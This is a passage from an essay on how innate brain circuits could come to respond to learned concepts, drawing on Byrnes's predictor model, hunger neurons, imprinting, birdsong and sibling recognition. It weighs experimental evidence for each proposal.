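Byrnes's main illustration is digestion. An animal benefits from producing digestive enzymes shortly before it eats, and *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* credits Pavlov with showing that food cues increase secretions from the salivary glands, stomach and pancreas before a meal. In Byrnes's model, the predictor's output normally sets how much enzyme the animal makes, but an innate circuit can override it. If food arrives and there is too little enzyme, the circuit increases production. If the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come,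 the circuit stops production. Each override corrects the predictor's weights. After enough experience, the upward and downward corrections should roughly cancel out.

In the table, the cellar's weight fell when the cellar was empty because the supervisor sent 0. A circuit that instead deferred whenever its detector was silent would learn nothing from an empty cellar, and the child might stay nervous there for years. Some override has to end the fear after enough time without harm.

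Byrnes finds a possible example in a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at school but wanted to join the stage crew for a play. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he later enjoyed adjusting the stage lights. On Byrnes's reading, the predictors kept sending fear signals until an innate circuit overrode them and returned the body to normal because nothing was happening. The override then produced the errors that retrained the predictors. Byrnes admits that this feels like one speculation piled on another, and a single recollection of a cure could fit many theories of fear.

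The same loop lets a predictor make predictions more than a fraction of a second ahead. Suppose a friend stares at the child's shoulder and then says "spider". The stare has no weight at first, so the output is 0. A moment later, the word raises the output to 0.875, and the innate circuit defers to it. That value becomes the supervisor signal for the moment before, so the weight on the stare rises from 0 to about 0.44. Learning from a later prediction closely resembles temporal difference learning, a method that reinforcement learning programs use to estimate future reward.

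Byrnes has reasoned through this loop but not simulated it, and one reader of the series noticed a possible problem. When the context is constant and the circuit is deferring, the output has to match what it will be 0.3 seconds later. A steady output meets that condition, but so does one that rises and falls every 0.3 seconds. The model needs something more to rule out such oscillations, though real neurons may well supply it.

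In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the two modes to young children who are scared of strangers. An innate detector responds to the presence of an adult, and the predictors give no reassuring signal, so the innate circuit produces fear. This trains the predictors to predict fear around that person. If the adult stays and plays, and nothing bad happens, the circuit eventually relaxes and the predictors learn to predict that relaxed state instead. At the next meeting, their output prevents the fear. Byrnes offers this as practice in using the model and doesn't insist that children's brains work this way. The example illustrates how a crude detector for "adult human" could lead to different reactions to an aunt and a plumber, without the genome containing any information about either.

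### Finding a concept by its examples

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a more direct method. If evolution had some reason to connect a reward to the concept of a tree, the genome could carry a few pictures of trees. Once the brain had formed its concepts, a search could find the neuron that responded most strongly to those pictures and attach the reward to it. The commenter did not think the genome contains literal pictures, but assumed that some compressed set of constraints could serve the same purpose. Philosophers call this kind of specification extensional because it identifies a concept by the things it applies to rather than by a definition.

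In symbols, if *a*ⱼ(*e*) is the response of neuron *j* to example *e*, the search picks the neuron with the largest total

*a*ⱼ(*e*₁) + *a*ⱼ(*e*₂) + … + *a*ⱼ(*e*ₙ).

A predictor does almost the same thing. If its weights start at zero, the learning rate η is very small and the supervisor sends 1 for each example, then after one pass through the examples the weight on neuron *j* is approximately η times that total. The neuron the search selects therefore also gets the largest weight. The practical difference is that the commenter's method needs stored examples and some way of presenting them to the finished brain, while a predictor's examples come from ordinary life and the innate detector labels them.

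Ten pictures of trees would not reliably identify a brain's neuron for trees. They are also pictures of plants, daylight and the outdoors, and a neuron for any of these might respond more strongly. Adding pictures of lawns and clouds, labelled as non-trees, would rule out some of these alternatives. Even then, the examples would not determine whether palms, bonsai or plastic Christmas trees count as trees. That would depend on how the particular brain had learned to categorize things.

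The commenter accepted this and thought it explained why people's instincts seem to become unreliable in strange new cases, since natural selection needed the link to work only in situations that ancestors met. The commenter suggested that the genome could pick out death in a similar way, as the thing that follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that those ideas are also learned concepts and just as hard for the genome to refer to. The reply is persuasive for "unable to act", but less so for pain, which has its own nerve fibres.

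The commenter pointed out that toddlers endanger themselves without apparent fear until they understand the world better, as one would expect if the link cannot form until the concept exists. The reply was that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and is more than a long sleep. If the genome had prepared an aversion to death, children should show it as soon as they grasp the idea. The reply seems stronger, since a search of stored examples would need no further lessons once the concept existed. A predictor would still need some innate reaction to accompany death often enough to train it.

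### Hunger neurons that respond before the first bite

If innate circuits accept predictions, neurons in the hypothalamus should sometimes react to an event before it happens. *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports neurons that do this in mice. The study looked at two kinds of cell. AgRP neurons become active when the body is short of energy, and make an animal seek and eat food. POMC neurons have the opposite effect. The researchers gave the cells a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre while the mice moved about.

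When mice that had gone without food overnight received a pellet of chow, the signal from their hunger neurons was 37 per cent lower five minutes later, and about 96 per cent of the change came before the first bite. The usual view had been that these neurons follow hormones and nutrients in the blood, so their activity should change gradually as a meal takes effect. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter reduced the signal by 54 per cent in hungry mice and by 24 per cent in mice that had just had free access to food and showed no response to chow.

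The neurons' response also depended on whether the mice could reach the food. Peanut butter in a container that the mice could see and smell but not open reduced the signal by 39 per cent after two minutes. When the researchers hid it under the cage, so that the mice could only smell it, the signal was down 12 per cent after one minute and back to normal by eight minutes. The hunger neurons became active again when the researchers took chow away from the mice, but far more slowly than they had quietened. The time constant was about 15 seconds for the fall and about 258 seconds for the recovery, even when the chow had been there for only two minutes.

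Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons anticipate the effect of a meal. This looks a lot like Byrnes's two modes, with the hypothalamus using an early estimate of the meal and correcting it if the meal doesn't come. But the experiment did not test his model, and it doesn't show how much of the estimate the mice had learned. Every mouse responded to chow on its first trial, but laboratory mice eat chow every day, and the researchers had let them encounter peanut butter beforehand. Chocolate was new to them, and their hunger neurons responded to it the first time, which suggests an innate response to its smell or some generalisation from other foods. The response did become faster with experience, as its time constant fell from 40 seconds on the first trial to 17 on the fourth.

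Learning has a clearer role in other experiments. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* describes an experiment in which researchers artificially activated hunger neurons in mice and offered the mice unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellets on two separate days. At first the pellets caused only a modest release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, but the response was much larger once the mice had experience of the food. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that animals eat more in a place where food has reliably appeared, but only if they were hungry while they learned about the place. This is consistent with an internal state controlling what a circuit learns.

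A predictor of nutrition also needs a signal about whether nutrition arrived. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) found that the sight and smell of food reduce the activity of these hunger neurons quickly but briefly, while calories reduce it more slowly and with a lasting effect. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, feedback from the gut after eating lets the neurons' response to a food cue come to reflect the calories that follow. The gut can detect calories whatever the food looks or smells like, so its feedback would be a good training signal for the predictor.

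The smell of food appears to reach these neurons through the cortex. *Olfactory inputs to appetite neurons in the hypothalamus* (Kuang, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) traced indirect connections from several olfactory areas of the cortex and found that hunger and satiety neurons receive input from different combinations of these areas. The genome can plausibly set up such a route. But fibres scatter unpredictably within the piriform cortex, so something along the route probably has to learn which patterns of activity indicate peanut butter.

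### The amygdala, the fruit fly and Byrnes's guesses

Fear conditioning is the standard laboratory example of an innate reaction becoming attached to a new cue. An animal hears a tone just before a mild shock, and after a few repetitions it freezes at the tone alone. This learning depends heavily on the amygdala. In predictor terms, the tone is part of the context, freezing is the reaction and the shock provides the ground truth. Almost any theory of learning is consistent with this result, but Byrnes's model predicts more specifically that the amygdala contains many small groups of cells, each with a genetically fixed target and its own supervisor. For example, one group might always produce goosebumps, though the thoughts that activate it would differ from person to person.

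Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues that followed two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins. The two groups became active in very different circumstances and connected to different cells downstream. This fits the prediction about fixed targets but does not address the supervisors. For those, Byrnes cites a 2020 paper by Verharen and colleagues on dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. He expects to find predictors for bodily reactions in four of the five regions that these neurons seem to supervise. This is suggestive, but Byrnes both made the prediction and judged which regions fit it.

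The fruit fly offers the closest anatomical match to these predictors. Its mushroom body, a centre for learning associations, receives smell signals through cells whose inputs are effectively random. Marblestone's essay in *Asterisk* reports that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. A predictor needs this combination of unpredictable inputs and teaching signals that go to fixed places, and the fly's very small brain repeats it many times. Byrnes says that the compartments use dopamine as a supervisory signal and mentions some genetic evidence that they share an evolutionary origin with the mammalian forebrain. Marblestone is more cautious, saying that the fly's wiring suggests an ancient structure for training many predictors.

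The fly may also combine learning with inborn knowledge. Byrnes recalls a 2020 study by Li and colleagues in which some output neurons of the mushroom body received additional signals that apparently bypass the random stage. If those signals serve as context, the genome could set useful weights for them in advance, and the fly would do slightly better than chance from birth. A reader of Byrnes's series had suggested that human predictors get a similar head start. Byrnes would bet against it, but thinks it would change little even if it existed, because nearly all of the information in the adult circuit would still come from learning.

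The algorithm is better supported than its location in the human brain. Byrnes proposes that most predictors are groups of medium spiny neurons, the main cell type of the striatum, and that those for bodily reactions lie in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. There might be dozens or hundreds of them. He thinks their supervisor signals arrive through dopamine neurons, but he doesn't know whether these carry the ground truth or the error. These anatomical claims are conjecture. Byrnes says he lacks "super-solid evidence either way", and he has already withdrawn much of the anatomy in his 2022 version as incorrect.

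Byrnes has a separate theory that the cerebellum contains about 300,000 predictors, which anticipate signals elsewhere in the nervous system to make up for delays. He gets this number by dividing the 15 million Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's main output neurons, by 50 per predictor, an estimate from mice. If the theory is right, predictors are common in the brain, but those in the cerebellum would mostly serve timing, not motivation. Byrnes notes that people can live independently without a cerebellum, so his account of motivation doesn't depend on it.

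### Whether the genome now refers to spiders

After training, the child has a circuit that fires at the sight of a spider, at the word "spider" and at the thought of one. Apart from sometimes firing at centipedes and cobwebs, it behaves much like the circuit in Turner's definition of a direct reference. But that definition excludes connections formed through learning.

The same genome could have produced a circuit for a different concept. Suppose a child grows up in a house without spiders, where an older brother keeps sending small clockwork mice across the floor. The detector responds to the mice, the predictor gives weight to the concept of a clockwork mouse, and the child later flinches when someone mentions one. If the genome referred to spiders, this child's circuit would have become tied to the wrong concept, even though every part of it worked as the genes specified.

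This distinction hardly matters for natural selection. Ancestral children met many spiders and no clockwork mice, so the predictor would nearly always have learned to respond to something worth avoiding. The method depends on an innate signal that is often present with the concept and often absent without it. Skittering shapes and calories in the gut can provide such a signal, but an explanation of Marblestone's shame at LeCun's imagined disapproval still needs one.

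## Learning a target during a sensitive period: imprinting, birdsong and kin recognition

A gosling follows its own mother rather than other geese, although no gene could describe her. An inborn detector for large moving objects would also respond to other geese, dogs and farmers. But soon after hatching, the large moving object nearby is nearly always the mother, so even a crude detector is enough if the gosling learns from it only at that age.

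Suppose a gosling will meet 500 objects in its life that set off the detector. If it attached itself to one at random, it would have a 1 in 500 chance of choosing its mother. Now suppose it can learn only during the few hours after hatching, when 95 per cent of goslings see only their mother. The same detector then leads to the right animal 95 per cent of the time. Choosing one object out of 500 takes about nine bits of information, and the timing supplies most of them. Biologists call a stretch of development in which a circuit learns readily, and after which it is largely fixed, a sensitive period.

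### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, called the general method "proxy matching" in the discussion of Turner's essay. The genome specifies a simple circuit whose activity correlates with something the learning parts of the brain will later represent well. This proxy trains a learned circuit, which gradually takes over from it. The proxy only has to distinguish the right target from whatever else is around during learning.

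Cannell uses the same idea to explain sexual attraction, empathy and jealousy. Jealousy would take two steps. Attraction first fixes attention on a particular person. Inborn circuits that respond to smiles, gaze and tone of voice can then help attach jealousy to signs that this person is attracted to someone else. Cannell notes that people get angry at objects more readily than they get jealous of them, which would make sense if jealousy needs the extra step. This account is a hypothesis fitted to familiar facts and lacks the experimental evidence that supports imprinting.

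Byrnes turns imprinting into a specific circuit in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. The genome sets aside one predictor for "mother" and gives it visual inputs. A crude detector for mother-like objects sits in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. The circuit then works as follows:

1. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the detector sends a supervisor signal whenever it responds to something. The predictor strengthens its connections from whatever visual activity is present.
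2. After 16 hours, the predictor receives an error signal of zero whatever the bird sees, so its connections stay as they are.
3. From then on, the predictor's output is high when the bird sees something that resembles what it saw during those hours. Innate circuits reward the gosling for being near that thing and looking at it, and for planning to get near it.

Once the window closes, this amounts to Byrnes's deferring mode with no override to end it.

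As with the flinch, innate circuits can then respond to this particular goose without having to find the neurons that represent her. Byrnes says he has not read enough about imprinting to know whether the model is correct.

### What chicks learn from a rotating box

The figure of 13 to 16 hours comes from the psychologist Eckhard Hess, who in the 1950s showed mallard ducklings of different ages a moving decoy. Domestic chicks have a longer sensitive period, which *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), a review of the chick research, places in the first few days after hatching. Thyroid hormones help control it, though extra hormone cannot extend it beyond about ten days. Researchers have also extended it by injecting drugs that act on GABA, a chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another. The genome can apparently start and end the sensitive period through fairly ordinary chemistry.

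In a typical experiment, researchers hatch chicks in the dark and show each one a rotating object lit from inside, either a red box or a blue cylinder. They later let the chick choose between the two. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach activity directed at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. Fifteen minutes with the object can produce a preference that lasts at least two days.

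Goslings separated from their mothers have become attached to boots and boxes. Newborn spiny mice can come to prefer the smell of cinnamon or cumin. The gosling's mistake is good evidence that imprinting relies on a crude cue combined with timing, because an inborn concept of a mother goose should have ruled out the boot.

The learning depends on part of the chick's forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. Chicks do not imprint if researchers remove it from both sides of the brain before training, and McCabe reports no other detectable effects on behaviour. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM electrically for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses a second. The chicks later approached a light that flashed at the frequency of their own stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect. This fits poorly with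 Byrnes's model, because the chicks acquired a preference without any mother-like object for the detector to respond to. Activity in the IMM at the right age can apparently become a target even when it has nothing to do with a hen.

Chicks also have an inborn preference for hens, but it seems to be separate from their learned preferences. Gabriel Horn's group at Cambridge, which included Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis, found the first sign of this in experiments on IMM damage. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, the damage was very effective at eliminating learned preferences for boxes and cylinders, but only partly effective when the chicks had trained with a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. The researchers then took the stuffed bird apart and showed chicks its pieces in different positions. The results suggested that the inborn preference was for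 the head and neck, and later work suggested that it depended on the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

Chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator do not show this preference, but a little handling is enough to bring it out. McCabe attributes it to a different mechanism from imprinting, mainly because a neurotoxin that impairs imprinting leaves the preference intact. The preference is far from a concept of a hen, since the chicks will approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator.

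The evidence that chicks have an inborn preference for the head region is weaker than it seems. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that the original conclusion rested mostly on indirect or negative results. For example, chicks showed no preference between a complete stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box, but an insensitive test would have given the same result. The evidence for some kind of inborn preference is stronger. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds generally preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one in the first five minutes of their visual experience.

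The preference for heads cannot be the only thing that trains Byrnes's predictor, because chicks imprint on boxes. Movement and sound are better candidates because, according to *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, they are the most effective features for getting a chick to approach. The inborn preference for heads could still make a chick more likely to imprint on a hen when several moving things are nearby. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that chicks become more strongly attached to objects they would have approached anyway. Morton and Johnson modelled CONSPEC and CONLERN in human babies on this division between an inborn bias in attention and later learning.

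Soon after chicks start to approach an object, they prefer one that looks slightly different, and only later do they strongly prefer the familiar one. Byrnes's model does not predict this early preference for novelty. If reward simply increased with the predictor's output, the closest match should always be the most attractive. McCabe suggests that the early preference helps a chick learn what its mother looks like from different angles.

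### A frozen predictor and a changing code

Drift in the brain's code would be a problem for a frozen predictor, and in imprinting that drift could start within hours. McCabe describes recordings in which the number of IMM neurons responding to the imprinting object rises, falls, then rises again to about three times its original level a day after training began.

This process depends on sleep. In one experiment, some chicks rested in the dark between five and eleven hours after training began, while a turning wheel kept disturbing the others. The two groups then swapped conditions. The chicks that rested first ended with an average preference score of 85, and those disturbed first scored 56, which is barely a preference. If the right IMM is intact after training, the memory also spreads within about a day to a store that nobody has located, and the chick can then remember the object without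 either IMM. A predictor tuned to the IMM's activity at the end of training would receive quite different signals the next day.

The connections probably do not become fixed as early or as completely as Byrnes supposes. If chicks meet the other object the day after training, their preference for the original one weakens, though less so after longer training. Living with other chicks also weakens an attachment to a box. But if the connections can still change, something has to keep them tied to the same target.

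The predictor's own output might do this. Suppose that after the sensitive period, an innate circuit sends a supervisor signal of 1 whenever the output is above 0.6, and otherwise makes no correction. Suppose also that drift multiplies the output by 0.99 each day, and that the gosling learns from one sight of its mother a day, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each sighting halves the gap between the output and 1, so the output *y* settles where

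*y* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99*y*, or *y* ≈ 0.99.

With fixed connections, the output would fall to 0.03 within a year. The rule is hypothetical but testable. If it holds, a gosling kept away from its mother for 51 days would lose the attachment, because 0.99⁵¹ is just below 0.6. Anything that resembled the mother closely enough to push the output above 0.6 would also start to train the predictor.

Slow drift might not matter much to a gosling, which needs its mother for only part of its life.

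### A song stored and then practised

A young male zebra finch learns its song by copying an adult male, its tutor. The tutor's song is a learned target, like the gosling's mother, but the finch has to reproduce it as well as recognise it. The bird normally memorises the song by about 35 days of age, then practises until its own song settles at around 90 days. During practice, its brain has to score each attempt against its memory of the tutor's song, which its genes did not specify.

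Inborn cues still influence what the bird learns. In *Mind the gap*, Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) found that young zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), tested whether dopamine neurons signal how well a bird is singing. They recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area containing dopamine neurons, in 26 finches. As each bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one chosen syllable in about 44 per cent of renditions, so the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake.

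Seventeen neurons responded to these errors. Their firing rate fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by 77 per cent when the syllable was undistorted. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons sent fibres to Area X, a region that birds need for song learning, and 13 of those 14 responded to errors.

If this is a reward prediction error, the response should depend on how often the bird has heard the mistake. Score a clean syllable as 1 and a distorted one as 0. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about 49 per cent of the time and another about 20 per cent of the time, which makes the expected scores 0.51 and 0.80. A clean rendition therefore exceeds expectations by

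1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for the first syllable, and 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 for the second.

Firing rose by 67 and 22 per cent, roughly in proportion. Distorted renditions fit less well, because they fall short by 0.51 and 0.80 but firing fell by almost the same amount in both cases, 59 and 63 per cent. Gadagkar and colleagues note that in experiments with food or juice, dopamine firing also depends only weakly on how far a reward falls short of what was expected.

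When the bird was silent, the neurons did not respond differently to clean and distorted recordings. They should have if the distorted sound were simply unpleasant, so it seems to have counted as a mistake only when the bird was singing.

Those birds already knew their songs, but in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in Area X in six young males that were still practising theirs. They scored each rendition of a syllable by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after unusually good renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after unusually poor ones for all 25. Dopamine also predicted how the song would change over the next few hundred renditions.

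This is good evidence that dopamine guides practice, but less direct evidence that the bird compares its song with its tutor's. Even if dopamine reinforced arbitrary sounds, the adult song would end up close to the renditions that had come with the most dopamine. The comparison has further support, because when a young bird was adding a feature of its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions with that feature came with more dopamine than renditions without it.

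How the brain makes the comparison is still unknown. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that one circuit both stores the song and detects mistakes. In their simulation, the circuit learns to cancel the tutor's song as the bird hears it. Its output depends on *h* − *m*, where *h* is the sound the bird hears at a given moment and *m* is the sound it has learned to expect at that moment. The output is almost zero for a perfect copy and large for a mistake. A simple reinforcement learning program trained using this output learned to copy a real finch's song.

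A circuit like this would largely avoid the address problem, because the genome could specify where the memory forms and connect that place to the dopamine neurons in advance. The finch brain has a suitable connection, in which an area that seems to receive information about singing errors sends fibres to the ventral tegmental area. Activating these fibres when an adult bird sings at a certain pitch teaches it to avoid that pitch.

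Marblestone adds in *Asterisk* that the error signals are suppressed when a male sings to a potential mate. An inborn circuit can therefore affect when the comparison matters without containing any description of the song. Marblestone thinks the bird's brain builds something like one of Byrnes's predictors for "this matches my tutor" and then uses the predictor's output as a reward.

### How people recognise siblings

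People cannot directly perceive whether someone is related to them. In 1891, Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together lose sexual interest in one another, which would usually prevent sex between siblings. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that evolution must have supplied at least some of the cues for identifying siblings. To learn these cues, the brain would have to check them against who is actually related, which it does not yet know.

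They propose two cues. One is seeing your mother care for a newborn. A younger child cannot have seen this with an older sibling, so the other cue is how many years the two live together while growing up. They tested the proposal in surveys of more than 600 people. They measured altruism by how many favours participants had done for a sibling in the past month and how willing they were to donate a kidney. Participants also ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between siblings, and reported how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling.

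The numbers below are correlations between each measure and years of living together, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | No chance to see mother caring for sibling as a newborn | Probably saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

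When the mother cue was present, altruism and sexual aversion were generally high however long the siblings had lived together. Without it, both rose with the years they had lived together, taking roughly 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of kinship, which affects both generosity and sexual aversion. Years lived together even predicted these feelings towards siblings whom participants believed to be adopted or step-siblings, so this cue seems to work independently of what people believe.

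These are correlations, and even 0.41 accounts for only 17 per cent of the variation in altruism. The researchers counted the mother cue as present if someone had lived with a sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother, but did not ask what participants had seen. For moral opposition, the difference between the two columns could easily be due to chance on the study's main test (*p* = 0.12).

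The results are also evidence against a short sensitive period like the gosling's, because the total years siblings lived together predicted altruism and aversion better than the age at which they began living together.

### Taiwanese couples raised together

A marriage custom in Taiwan provides a harsher test. Until the mid-twentieth century, many families adopted a young girl and raised her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf used household registers to compare these "minor marriages" with ordinary arranged marriages between adults. He reports in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* that women adopted early had 40 per cent fewer children and were three times as likely to divorce.

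Fertility also depended on the girl's age when she arrived. Women adopted before their first birthday had about 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 229 for those adopted at three and 266 for those adopted at nine. Wolf concludes that living together before age ten reduces attraction, especially if it begins before three.

The husband's age when the couple met made little difference if he was under eight. This puzzled Wolf, because wives in these families had so little power that the husbands must have felt the aversion too. Lieberman and colleagues' mother cue might explain it. Many of the girls were nursed by their future mothers-in-law, so a boy of two and a boy of six would both have seen their mother caring for a baby. But fertility jumped if the husband was eight when they met, even though he could have seen the same thing. Wolf's own explanation is that children so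 far apart in age don't play together much.

Fertility and divorce are indirect measures of attraction, and a girl given away as a baby could have had other reasons for an unhappy marriage. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) describes a similar criticism by Lieberman and Donald Symons. Luo looked for a sensitive period by surveying Chinese students about their attitudes to incest. The 322 students analyzed each had one sibling, of the opposite sex. An age gap of less than three years went with stronger aversion in only one of the four groups, men who lacked the mother cue, most of whom had an older sister. In that group, men with the smaller gap had an average score of 9.85, compared with 7.15 for men with a larger gap. Luo had predicted this pattern, but the group contained only 75 men.

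Later studies have given mixed support to the role of living together. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* concludes that it influences sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness does. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent living with a sibling predicted aversion only when the sibling was of the same sex. Lieberman and colleagues had found the reverse for moral opposition to incest.

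If the brain relies on these cues, siblings raised apart should lack the usual aversion. Tooby made this prediction when UCSB (2007) announced the study, and suggested that it might explain some cases of incest, but the survey did not establish it. The Taiwanese case, in which unrelated people seem to have treated each other as siblings, is the better-documented failure.

### Turner's reply

Turner does not think imprinting shows that the genome has overcome information inaccessibility, because the examples rely on things the senses detect directly, where the obstacle doesn't arise. Another commenter suggested that the genome could specify a face detector and store the face a baby sees most often. Turner accepted that this could work, but doubted that it would locate the concept of "family" in the person's world model. In reply to a similar doubt, Cannell said that proxy matching does locate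 learned concepts, but only when the early environment is fairly normal.

Turner is right that sensory cues, such as movement and sound, start the process, but the animal can learn something more abstract. McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape and later preferred a new matching pair to a new pair that didn't match. They had apparently learned the relation "same", which no individual object has. Lieberman and colleagues' participants reported disgust when they only imagined the sexual contact, so the human reactions also extend beyond perception.

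The cue for a younger sibling also depends partly on learning. A child who sees a woman nursing a baby has to recognise her as their own mother, which they can do only because they learned who their mother was. Lieberman and colleagues describe the bond with the mother as an anchor for identifying siblings. Once innate circuits can respond to one learned target, they can use it to help find another, much as in Cannell's account of jealousy.

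Longer chains would be less reliable. If each step attached to the right target 95 per cent of the time, a chain of three steps would succeed about 86 per cent of the time and a chain of ten about 60 per cent. Each step would also need its own detectable cue.

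## Innate teaching signals and starting concepts that shape what is learned

Predictors and imprinting attach an inborn reaction to something the brain has learned to represent. An inborn signal could also act earlier, by influencing which concepts form. If the genome reserves a circuit and supplies the signal that selects its training examples, it determines in advance where the resulting concept will form.

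### Learning to see hands from things that get moved

Babies notice hands early and use them to work out what other people are trying to do. Yet hands are hard to learn to recognise, because they are small, constantly change shape and rarely stand out. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012) describes a program that learns to find hands with the help of one simple bias, a built-in detector for "mover" events. In these events, something moving reaches a stationary thing and changes it, as when a hand picks up a cup.

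The detector divides the video frame into small square cells and reports a mover event when a cell goes through this sequence:

1. Nothing changes in the cell for at least two seconds.
2. Movement enters the cell and leaves it again within a second.
3. The cell stays still for another two seconds or more.
4. The cell now looks different from how it looked before the movement.

This rule does not refer to hands, or even to objects. A ball that rolls through the cell and leaves the background unchanged does not count.

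The researchers used 30 black-and-white videos, totalling about 65 minutes, of people walking, gesturing and handling things. They scaled the images to roughly the detail a three- to six-month-old baby could see from up to two metres away. Whenever the program detected an event, it cut out the surrounding patch as a presumed image of a hand and tracked it for two seconds. About 65 per cent of the 2,500 patches collected showed a hand. The program then trained a standard image classifier to tell these patches from others nearby.

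When this first classifier reported a hand, it was right 97 per cent of the time, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands. It was probably more accurate than its training labels because the patches mislabelled as hands showed many different things, while the real hands resembled one another.

The program then learned on its own to find more hands by combining two methods. One recognised a hand by its appearance, and the other by its position, following the body from the face along the arm. A hand in a familiar position could have an unfamiliar shape, which gave the appearance method a new example. Hands recognised by their appearance likewise gave the position method examples of new positions. After three rounds, the program did nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

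To find out how much the mover signal contributed, the researchers tried other ways of choosing the 2,500 training patches.

| How the program chose its patches | Share that showed a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
| Fast movement of any kind | 16.8% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

They also compared two classifiers, each set to find 2 per cent of the hands. The one trained on movers was right 91 per cent of the time, and the one trained on general movement 27 per cent. Babies can also watch their own hands, but a classifier trained on hands filmed from their owner's viewpoint was right less than 5 per cent of the time when it had to recognise other people's hands handling objects.

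The results show how much a very simple signal can help a weak learner that has seen only an hour of video. The low figures don't rule out a general learner discovering hands, because image recognition has improved greatly since 2012.

Mover events can also teach a program to tell where someone is looking, because people usually look at a thing as they reach for it. At each event, the program stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new face was looking, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, weighting closer matches more. The researchers filmed eight people moving objects around a table, trained the program on seven of them and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each person. On 807 test pictures, its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same faces. The researchers had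 dropped any picture that both adults misjudged by more than 30 degrees, which made the test slightly easier.

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes this as a chain in which movers are used to identify hands, and hands are then used to detect gaze. But in the program, mover events train the gaze detector directly, so the hand classifier's mistakes don't affect it. Gaze learning does depend on a ready-made face detector, which the researchers included because babies seem to detect faces before they learn to follow gaze.

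It is less clear whether babies learn this way. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which children aged 3 to 30 months spent more time looking at hands when the people on screen used them for more complex actions. This effect was stronger in older children. According to *Why are you looking at me?*, infants shift from looking mostly at faces to looking increasingly at hands over their first two years. Both findings fit the model, but they would fit many other accounts of learning equally well. Ullman and colleagues suggest a sharper test, in which babies repeatedly watch a mechanical device move objects. If mover events create the concept of a hand, the babies should develop the same expectations of the device as they have of hands.

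If the model is right, the genome could connect a reward circuit to the output of the hand classifier without containing any information about what hands look like. But the rest of the brain might form a separate concept of a hand elsewhere, and reading the word "hand" would activate that concept instead. To respond to the word as well, the classifier would need inputs from language areas, much like one of Byrnes's predictors.

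### Training objectives on a timetable

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, suggest that evolution has used such teaching signals throughout the brain. Their proposal concerns cost functions, which give a learning system a number to make as small as possible, such as the number of photographs it has mislabelled. Many artificial networks minimise a single cost *C* throughout training, whereas Marblestone and colleagues propose that area *a* of the brain at age *t* has its own cost, *C*(*a*, *t*).

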